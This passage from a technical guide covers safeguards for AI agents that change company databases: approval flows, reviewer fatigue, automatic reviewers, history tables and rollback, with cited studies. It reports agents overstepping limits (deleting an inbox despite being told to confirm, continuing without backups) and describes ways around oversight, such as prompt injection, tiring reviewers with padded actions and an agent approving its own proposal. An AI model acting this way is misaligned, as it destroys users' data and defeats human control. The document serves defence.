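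Dry runs also have technical limits. A rollback undoes only changes inside the database, so if a trigger calls an outside mail service, the emails may go out anyway. MySQL automatically commits statements that drop or alter a table, so a dry run of one would make the change permanent. The row count also omits changes in other tables, such as the tickets that a database may delete along with a customer. The tool should therefore refuse structural changes and also count the affected rows in dependent tables. It should accept only one statement at a time, because a commit included in the submitted text would end the transaction before the rollback.

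### Why the agent can't be in charge of the pause

An instruction to ask before large changes can be overridden by injected text, but it can also fail without an attack. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

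*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in 290 public reports about coding agents damaging, leaking or failing to protect files. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text during a long session, with some reports involving both problems. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that was missing from its working text.

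Built-in permission settings often can't replace a written instruction to ask for confirmation. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers wrote in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code, and estimates how many the program's own controls could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6% overall and 6.9% for the 290 rules about authorisation and approval. The true figures are probably lower, because human annotators confirmed only about 35% of the rules it classified as enforceable. Permission patterns check a command's text, so they can't enforce a rule like "ask above ten rows", which depends on what is in the database.

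*AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a database agent that treats every statement that changes data as high-risk. Before running one, the agent must present a plan with warnings and wait for the user to type something like "yes". It asks for a second confirmation for commands that empty or remove a table.

Bulk updates get too little scrutiny under this design. Overwriting 50,000 email addresses needs only one confirmation, the same as changing one ticket, although it can destroy as much as emptying the table. The agent also judges the risk itself, so whatever misleads it about the task can also mislead it about the need to ask. AskDB already sends data-changing statements through a separate function, and its developers could put the confirmation step there, where the model couldn't skip it. Phan and colleagues tested how well AskDB answers questions, using a simulated user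 who approved every request, so their results don't show whether the confirmations would stop a bad write.

The hypothetical company can enforce the pause by using separate database accounts for small and large changes. The triage agent's everyday account can change at most ten rows per statement, because a trigger in the database cancels anything larger. Larger changes require the weekly run's account, and only a separate approval program has the password for it. The agent can send that program proposals but can't approve them.

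The approval must also arrive through a channel that the agent can't use. If the agent can operate the reviewer's browser or send messages from the reviewer's account, it may be able to approve its own proposal.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human review in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

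143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. The planted command is much better evidence, since everyone should have refused it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they engage more with a plan than with a single command, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

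Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It used the study to justify making its own automatic reviewer the default, and it advertises that teams using the reviewer finish about 25% more code changes. None of the testers' own data was at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone responsible for a real database. Anthropic does not list the commands it planted.

Independent studies also find careless approval, though they don't report a comparable catch rate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so practitioners may be less careful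 than the figures suggest.

The survey also gives some reason to keep asking for confirmation before destructive writes. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A triage agent's request to make a bulk write should fall into both categories.

Zhong and colleagues found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases of file damage. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show enough for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run an installation script shows the script's name but not what it will do. Public reports can't show how often approval fails overall, but they show that people switch off a safeguard when it interrupts them too much.

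### How many requests to send

If the triage agent asked before every write, the company would get about 400 requests a day. People took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a conventional approval prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. At that pace, answering the requests would take almost two hours a day, and nearly all of them would concern a harmless change to one ticket.

Asking for confirmation only when a statement changes more than ten rows reduces the number of requests to about one a week. The company's legitimate writes change either a single ticket or, in the weekly run, 2,800 tickets, so a threshold of 1,000 would produce just as many requests as a threshold of ten while giving less protection.

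The ten-row threshold also needs a limit per run or per hour, like the quota of 60 changes for single tickets, so that a misled agent can't avoid asking for confirmation by working in small batches.

Row counts also don't measure how valuable the rows are. Ten wrong bank details could do more harm than 2,800 wrong priorities. An agent that is allowed to edit customer records may still need to ask before changing even one value in a sensitive column.

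#### A model of a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. A language model scores 125 coding-agent actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
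|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every request to the reviewer is worse because harmless requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones. Under the same assumptions, suppose the company's reviewer starts fresh each morning and can handle 50 requests before tiring. By the 90th of the day's 400 requests, the reviewer's reliability would be down to 20%. The reviewer would catch a hostile write that arrived at a random point in the day only about a third of the time.

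An attacker could deliberately tire the reviewer by adding harmless actions before the attack. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests and the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. At the hypothetical company, an outsider could create these harmless actions by filing tickets.

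The simulation's main result follows from its assumption that reviewers tire, so it doesn't establish how real people behave. Turan was the only person who labelled the actions, and three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which were risky. Anthropic's testers did get worse as sessions went on, which supports the direction of the effect. But even early in a session they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, while the simulated reviewer starts out perfect.

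#### Deciding in advance

Another way to reduce requests is to let people set rules beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model handle some actions and pass the rest to them, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

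People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% for the group with automatic review and 39.6% for the group that wrote rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers did reliably worse than the first group, but not reliably worse than the group with automatic review.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules settled few decisions, and when asked, participants usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group, people had approved 133. For example, 17 of the 29 people asked about permanently deleting an old timesheet allowed it. Some of the other actions were fairly innocent, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, so these rates don't directly measure harm.

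The triage agent is an easier case because the company knows its task in advance and can use database permissions, instead of confirmation requests, to control most of what the agent may do.

An agent that asks for confirmation less often should still ask before it finishes the task. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most current agents run a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. Salerno and colleagues note that the study's 48 participants preferred confirmation partway through. Reviewing a database write after the commit can reveal damage but not prevent it.

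### What a request should show

In the scenarios used by Hossain and colleagues, an action can look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before it. For example, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, but injected text leads the agent to put raw invoice rows into a file. When the agent then asks to send that file, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

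| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

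Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of replacing the log with a consequence statement is less certain. After adjustment, people shown the statement approved malicious requests 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 malicious requests with either interface.

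These volunteers refused far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did, even with the plainest prompt. One likely reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were malicious, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts. The company's reviewer would be in a situation more like the testers', since a bad bulk write should be rare.

The request for the failed-payment update could contain the following, with invented counts:

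| Part of the request | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| What the support team asked for, word for word | "Make last week's failed-payment tickets urgent" |
| The exact statement | The update, including its dates |
| Rows affected | 2,800, compared with about 2,800 in a normal week |
| Changes by value | 140 from low to urgent, 310 from normal to urgent, 2,350 unchanged |
| Sample | 20 random tickets, with their text and both priorities |
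| How to undo it | An administrator can restore last night's priorities from a backup |
| What the agent read first | The support team's rules, and no customer tickets |

The tool should produce all of this from the database and its own log. If the agent wrote the summary, a misled agent could describe a rewrite of the customer table as a routine update to priorities. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people could trust a confident but wrong summary too much, so each claim should link to the records behind it.

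A reviewer also needs more choices than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let people accept an action, reject it, or edit it before approving it. If the reviewer edits an SQL statement, the tool has to repeat the dry run, because a small change to the condition can select entirely different rows. Salerno and colleagues suggest distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent whose large update is refused may try the same change in smaller pieces.

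### When nobody answers

If nobody answers, the write shouldn't happen. An approval program that goes ahead after an hour without an answer gives an attacker a reason to act at night. For the weekly run, waiting does little harm because the tickets keep their old priorities for another day. If a delay would do serious harm, the company should name a second reviewer beforehand.

Approvals should also expire. If a reviewer approves the update on Monday and the approval program is down until Thursday, the tickets may have changed so much that the approval no longer applies. The tool's final comparison would catch many such changes, but asking the reviewer again is simpler.

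Claude Code offers one model for agents that run unattended. When its automatic reviewer blocks an action, the agent can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and asks a person. According to Anthropic, it ends the process if no person is available. The triage company could use a similar limit to stop a misled agent from repeating a request until somebody approves it.

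### What an automatic reviewer can add

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions that fixed rules haven't already allowed. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length only about the actions it flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also withholds tool results, because injected text would usually arrive there.

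On the same 1,053 planted commands that the human testers saw, this reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each side caught a command that the other missed, and the rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automatic reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automatic reviewer blocked, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes were unrelated to the automatic reviewer's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116. The difference suggests that some commands look harmless to both people and models. A second reviewer who sees the same command text may therefore add less than the company expects.

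The automatic reviewer does worse on real mistakes than on planted commands. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted a vague instruction as permission. For instance, when a person said to clean up a code change, the reviewer took this to cover overwriting its history. A reviewer could make the same mistake if a person said to "tidy up the ticket priorities" and the agent proposed to rewrite all 146,000.

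Withholding tool results creates a further problem for databases, because the row count from a dry run is a tool result. A reviewer designed like Anthropic's would see the text of the update but not how many rows it matches. The reviewer would need to get the count separately, from a source that injected text can't alter.

Anthropic's other evidence is more mixed. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious actions include deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, so auto mode may not have caused the lower rate. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the reviewer with invented cases. After Anthropic strengthened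 the reviewer, its miss rate in those tests fell from 12% to 7%.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review turned on. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts even without auto mode, so auto mode's reviewer had almost no successful attacks left to stop.

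An automatic reviewer can also flag questionable actions for a person to decide on, but this helps only if the person then refuses. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people still approved them in 142 of 308 cases. Hossain and colleagues tried blocking such actions outright, using a monitor that compared each action with the user's limits and its record of earlier steps. With blocking on, one agent carried out a forbidden action in six of 120 runs, down from 52, and another did so in seven, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The monitor needed a full record of events, however. When some events were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

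The limits on the weekly run's database account already provide most of the automatic checks, and do so more dependably than a language model could. A person is more useful for judging whether the new priorities make sense, which can't be determined from a row count. Anthropic promotes automatic review but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When confirmation helps

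Confirmation is most likely to help when requests are rare, they show the consequences, and the reviewer can judge them without relying on the agent. Before the DataTalks.Club deletion, for example, a request that listed the production database and its 1.9 million rows would have given Grigorev a good chance to notice that the agent was about to remove more than duplicates.

An independent reviewer is harder to find. The person who wrote the new urgency rules can check whether the update follows them but may not notice that the rules are wrong. A colleague who didn't write them might notice. If the reviewer is a language model, using a different model from the agent's may help, but both could still treat the same vague permission as approval or rely on the same misleading text.

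The reviewer's habits can also weaken the check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research on automation that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important points, but they don't test these measures on agents.

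The company could ask the reviewer to enter the expected number of rows before showing the actual number. Someone who has just typed 2,800 is unlikely to overlook 146,000. This step would be too tedious to repeat 400 times a day, but it takes only a few seconds if it's needed once a week.

Asking for confirmation doesn't help much when an agent reformats email addresses and some of the new ones are plausible but wrong, because the sample shown to the reviewer can easily miss them. Unless the tool compares every new address with the old one, a careful reviewer could still approve a change that gives a few hundred customers somebody else's address.

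## Holding writes back and reversing them

A careful reviewer can approve 50,000 reformatted email addresses and miss a few hundred wrong ones. The company can still protect itself by delaying the write to allow time to check the result before anyone relies on it, or by applying the write immediately and keeping enough information to reverse it. A delay slows every task, even when the write is correct. An undo takes little work until somebody needs it, but customers and other programs use the wrong data until the write is reversed.

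For ticket triage, undoing a write is better than delaying it. A wrong priority does little harm in an hour, but holding back an "urgent" label for an hour could leave an outage unattended. The address job can wait a day, and receipts and password resets soon go to a wrong address, where nobody can recall them. The company should delay that write and keep the old values.

### Ways to delay a write

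The simplest way to delay a write is to leave its transaction open and commit it after checking. Until then, other users see the old values, and if the connection drops, the database rolls the change back. But the changed rows stay locked, and PostgreSQL can't remove old row versions that the transaction might still need, so busy tables grow. These problems make an open transaction unsuitable for a review that takes hours, though it works for an automatic check that takes seconds.

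A queue avoids the long locks. The agent's tool stores each proposed change in a table of pending changes, and a separate program applies it after a set time unless somebody cancels it. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletions gives customers the same chance to cancel. A delay helps only if a person or a program checks the pending changes. A change can go out of date while it waits, so the program should apply it only if the row still holds the value the agent saw. The agent also needs to know that its change is pending, or it may read the old value and propose the change again.

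A database branch is a separate copy in which the agent can work freely. The company checks the result there, including any effects on related tables, then merges the changes into the live database. Some products create a branch almost instantly by sharing unchanged data with the original and storing only the differences. Merging is harder because the live database keeps changing. If a customer updates her address while the agent works on the branch, the merge has to keep her version, and the company may have to write that rule itself. A branch protects the live data only if the agent's credentials don't work on the live database, a condition that wasn't met at Replit.

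### Ways to keep the old values

With soft deletion, a program marks a row as deleted instead of removing it, and ordinary queries skip marked rows. The company can give the agent permission to set the mark but not to delete rows. A misled agent could still hide all 50,000 customer rows, which would stop the service just as deleting them would, but one statement would restore them.

Soft deletion complicates other work. Every query has to leave out the marked rows, and a rule that email addresses must be unique has to ignore them too, or a former customer couldn't register again with the same address. Data-protection law may also require the company to erase a person's details permanently, so it needs a second process for that. Soft deletion also doesn't help with overwriting, which replaces a row's contents without deleting the row.

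A history table makes it possible to restore overwritten values. Each time a value changes, the database copies the old one into this separate table. SQL Server and MariaDB have this feature built in, and a PostgreSQL administrator can add it with a trigger.

| Method | Delay | Extra storage | Locking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open transaction | Until somebody commits | Outdated row versions | Changed rows, for the whole wait | Blocks other people's updates |
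| Queue | A set waiting time | One entry per pending change | Brief, when the change takes effect | The change may be out of date |
| Branch | Until the merge | A full copy, or only the differences | Brief, at the merge | Conflicts with newer changes |
| Soft deletion | None | Every deleted row | As for any update | No protection from overwriting |
| History table | None | One entry per changed value | Slightly longer updates | Wrong values are live until somebody reverses them |

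### A history table for email addresses

The script below creates a history table for the hypothetical company. A superuser runs it once.

```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE ROLE history_keeper NOLOGIN;
CREATE SCHEMA history;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA history TO history_keeper;

CREATE TABLE history.emails (
  run         xid8        NOT NULL DEFAULT pg_current_xact_id(),
  customer_id bigint      NOT NULL,
  old_email   text,
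  new_email   text,
  changed_by  text        NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  changed_at  timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now()
);
GRANT INSERT ON history.emails TO history_keeper;

CREATE FUNCTION history.save_old_email() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $body$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO history.emails (customer_id, old_email, new_email)
  VALUES (OLD.id, OLD.email, NEW.email);
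  RETURN NULL;
END;
$body$;
ALTER FUNCTION history.save_old_email() OWNER TO history_keeper;

CREATE TRIGGER save_old_email
AFTER UPDATE ON support.customers
FOR EACH ROW WHEN (OLD.email IS DISTINCT FROM NEW.email)
EXECUTE FUNCTION history.save_old_email();

COMMIT;
```

The "run" column holds PostgreSQL's transaction ID, so all 50,000 entries from one bulk write have the same ID. They take up about 7.5 megabytes, at roughly 150 bytes each.

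The table also helps to find the mistakes. Suppose the agent's job was only to remove stray spaces and put every address in lower case. One query can apply those two changes to each old address and list every customer whose new address differs from the result. This would find every wrong address, even if only a few hundred of the 50,000 were wrong.

To reverse the whole run, an administrator uses its number:

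```sql
UPDATE support.customers AS c
SET email = h.old_email
FROM history.emails AS h
WHERE h.run = '48210'
  AND c.id = h.customer_id
  AND c.email IS NOT DISTINCT FROM h.new_email;
```

The last line protects newer changes. If 30 customers have corrected their own addresses since the run, the statement restores 49,970 addresses and leaves those 30 unchanged. It assumes the run changed each address only once, which is true if the approval program accepts only one statement per transaction. The reversal goes into the history table, so the administrator can reverse it too.

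The reversal can still fail if a new customer has registered with one of the old addresses. Addresses must be unique, so the database rejects the entire statement. The administrator then has to leave the address's previous owner out of the reversal and resolve the conflict by hand.

#### Why the agent must not write to the history

The agent's account needs no rights on the history table, because the trigger runs with the rights of a separate role that can only add entries. If the account could change the history table, a misled agent could overwrite the addresses in both tables. It could also replace an "old" address in the history with one that an attacker controls. If the administrator then reversed the agent's changes, the attacker's address would go into the customer's record, and the next password reset would go to the attacker. The agent's account must not own the customers table either,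 because an owner can switch off the table's triggers.

The company also shouldn't rely on the agent to save the old values itself. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on file changes, uploads and database queries, and deliberately caused protective steps to fail, such as saving a file's original contents before changing it. In 41 of 249 completed runs, the agent took the sensitive action anyway, without the protection. When the researchers caused failures at random points instead, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still finished the task, so a company that checked only the final result wouldn't have noticed.

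Telling the agent about the failure wasn't enough. In a further study, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which an agent still planned to continue after receiving genuine evidence that the protection was missing. They then built a program that checks the required conditions just before each sensitive action. They saw no unprotected actions in 576 scheduled runs with the program, and 97 violations in the runs without it. The trigger gives the address job a similar guarantee by saving the old address in the same transaction as the update. If the copy fails, perhaps because the disk is full, the database cancels the update too.

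### Compensating actions and sagas

Some effects cannot be exactly reversed. If a customer has already received a cancellation notice, for example, the company can only take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the effect, such as sending a correction.

The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, is an alternative to holding one transaction open for hours. A program splits a long job into short transactions, commits each one as it goes and prepares a compensating action for it. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

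Suppose the company's agent handles a complaint by marking an order as returned, issuing a refund and emailing the customer. If the refund fails, the program removes the "returned" mark and never sends the email. If the agent had sent the email first, the program would have to send an apology as well. Steps that can't be undone should therefore come last. Because each step of a saga commits separately, other people can see the half-finished state. A compensating action, such as removing the "returned" mark, can also fail and need a person to step in.

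Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this reasoning to agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. They sort actions by reversibility, much as Waghmare and Sufi do, and argue that a better model cannot avoid the work of offsetting a compensable action once the agent has taken it. This follows directly from their definitions, but it means in practice that a company gets more from tools with a working "cancel" operation than from a cleverer agent.

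When a user changes a request, one proposed rule has the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, return to the point just before it and keep all earlier work. In 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting again from the beginning, which discarded 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated and the changes came from users, so the experiment didn't test recovery from a damaged database.

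### Holding back a whole task

A queue that releases changes one at a time can miss harm that arises only from their combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a staff channel. Each step looks normal, but together they leak the key.

Cordon holds back a task's effects until the task ends. Changes to files go into a temporary copy, and outgoing messages wait in an "outbox". Cordon also records which earlier results each action used. At the end it checks everything together, then either commits the changes and releases the messages or discards them all. One of its checks is well suited to bulk writes. If a routine clean-up command tries to delete too many files, Cordon detects this from the full set of pending deletions and stops the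 task.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, with an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action every time. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, stopped the action in 14 workflows, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon intercepted it in all 45.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. Some workflows contained misleading material, but nobody designed an attack to get past Cordon. An interception can also end in a request for approval, so the outcome may still depend on a reviewer.

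Tasks took an average of 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.35 seconds (22.7% longer) when every approval request was granted and 23.64 seconds when every request was refused. The refusals saved time by ending risky tasks early, so neither figure measures how much time Cordon would add to harmless tasks. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

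Chen and colleagues also tested rollback in 15 trials across five scripted failures. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

These tests used files and commands, not databases. Cordon copies the working folder before each command, so preparation takes longer as the folder grows. Copying a large customer database before every command would be impractical. A database version would need transactions or branches instead, and would have the drawbacks of whichever it used.

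### Refusing a write that has no inverse

A program can also look for a way to undo a write before allowing it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had people write rules for each tool an agent could use, stating which other action reverses its effect and what is lost in reversing it. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and scores that sequence from 0 to 1.

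An exact inverse scores close to 1 and an irreversible action scores 0. For a compensating action, POLAR multiplies the rule-writer's confidence by the share that isn't lost. With a confidence of 0.95, for example, a 10% cancellation fee gives 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, while a 20% fee gives 0.76. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80, so it would block the cancellation with the 20% fee.

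The researchers tested POLAR on tau-squared-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which agents look up and change airline, shop and telephone records through fixed tools. These tasks are closer to work on a company database than Cordon's tests were, although the agents didn't write SQL. Six models attempted 150 runs in each of the three domains, with and without POLAR. The average task score rose with POLAR in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Most of the improvement was in weaker models on airline tasks, where four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points. The strongest model did worse with POLAR in all three domains, and its airline score fell from 0.660 to 0.541.

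POLAR did particularly badly on shop tasks, where it often blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system, even though the customer may have asked for them. Irreversibility is a good reason to check an action more carefully, but it doesn't make the action wrong.

The search for an inverse may not explain the improvement on airline tasks. When Kang and colleagues removed every rule that could supply an inverse, so that POLAR refused almost every change, one model's score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 under the full set of rules. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. The researchers didn't run the inverse actions to see whether they worked, and they didn't test any attacks. POLAR adds no model calls when it makes a decision, but somebody has to write and maintain rules for every tool. If the rules omit an irreversible effect, POLAR may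 approve it.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Other systems let the agent act, then restore an earlier state if the result is bad. STRATUS, described by Kang and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud services. It divides its work into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate "undo agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken, and the system uses a single measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to reverse a transaction. That measure makes sense for an outage but would be less useful for a customer database, because replacing addresses with plausible wrong ones causes no fault that a monitoring program could detect.

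Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, leave the decision to the agent. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores both the files and the agent's working text as they were at that point, and adds the note. The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, with three runs of each:

| What the agent did after a failed check | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
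|---|---|---|
| Carried on from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Started again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carried on, with a safety model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Could return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, the advantage of rewinding over starting again could be due to chance. On another set of 89 tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents completed 83.1% with rewinding, 78.7% when they carried on and 70.8% when they started again.

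One task shows why an exact copy matters. The agent had to keep six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that continued without going back created new damaged files that behaved correctly but didn't match the originals, so it failed the task. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before the mistake, recovered the original files and kept its earlier repairs.

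AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working folder. It can't reverse a network request or a change in an outside database, and another result suggests this could be dangerous. When the researchers restored the agent's working text but not its files, GPT-5.4 completed only 43.9% of tasks, fewer than when it carried on without rewinding. The restored text no longer matched the files. A database agent that rewound its working text but not the database would have the same mismatch, and might apply an update twice.

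After each failed attempt, a checking program also reported which requirement the agents hadn't met. A company may not have such a program. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test attacks or report how much time or storage the checkpoints used.

### What an undo can't repair

Restoring 50,000 addresses doesn't recall the messages sent while the addresses were wrong. If a password reset reached a stranger, the company has to treat the account as exposed, and if an agent sent customer records to an outsider, no change to the database will remove the outsider's copy. The company can reduce this risk by combining an undo with a delay. After a bulk write to the email column, it could hold receipts and notifications for an hour while it compares the old and new addresses. Password resets can't wait that long, but the company could temporarily refuse them for any address that has just changed.

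An undo can also destroy legitimate work. The condition at the end of the reversal statement keeps the undo from overwriting an address that a customer has since corrected, but it can't reverse decisions people made based on the agent's mistake. If staff merged two customer accounts because the agent had given them the same address, restoring the original addresses won't undo the merge. The longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more of these decisions people make.

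Returning an agent to a checkpoint can reverse an action, but it can also cause the agent to repeat one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, describes how this happens. After a restore, the model may word a repeated request slightly differently, so the receiving service treats it as new. The agent could then make a payment twice or reuse a permission that had already been used up. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of outside actions that survives the rewind, and reuse the recorded result instead of sending the request again. Cordon's outbox similarly gives each message a key so that it doesn't send the same message twice after a crash.

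Giving the agent its own undo tool creates another way to cause damage. A misled agent could reverse a month of legitimate corrections, or restore an address that a customer had abandoned because somebody else controlled the mailbox. Constraints and column rights would allow these reversals because they write values the table once held. The company should treat a large reversal as a bulk write that needs confirmation. If the triage agent needs an undo tool at all, it should be able to reverse only its own last change, and only if nobody else has changed the same ticket since. An administrator can handle any other reversals.

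### How rare rollback is in agent research

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they covered. Only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, the fewest for any operation, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

Even 27 may be an overestimate, because the count combines three abilities: correcting the agent's own stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. According to the survey, the last is rarer still, and it matters most when an agent has changed a company's records. Researchers' tests may be part of the reason. AppWorld and tau-bench, two popular sets of agent tasks, check whether the agent took the right action, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

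The survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete census. It also focuses on agents' memory and stored state, so the 6% doesn't show what share of working databases can reverse a write. Triggers and history tables are much older than AI agents, and a company can add them without waiting for agent developers to build rollback into their products.

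## Backups and recovery after a destructive write

Staff can use a history table to reverse a bad write only if an administrator had already set one up for the damaged column. Otherwise they have to find the old values in a backup. Suppose an agent at the hypothetical company encrypts all 50,000 customer email addresses at 09:00 on Tuesday 13 October. Staff notice at 13:00, and by then 30 customers who were already logged in have entered new addresses. The company has no history table, and the agent's account can update every table. How much the company can recover depends on which copies it made before 09:00 and whether the agent could reach them.

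### How point-in-time recovery works

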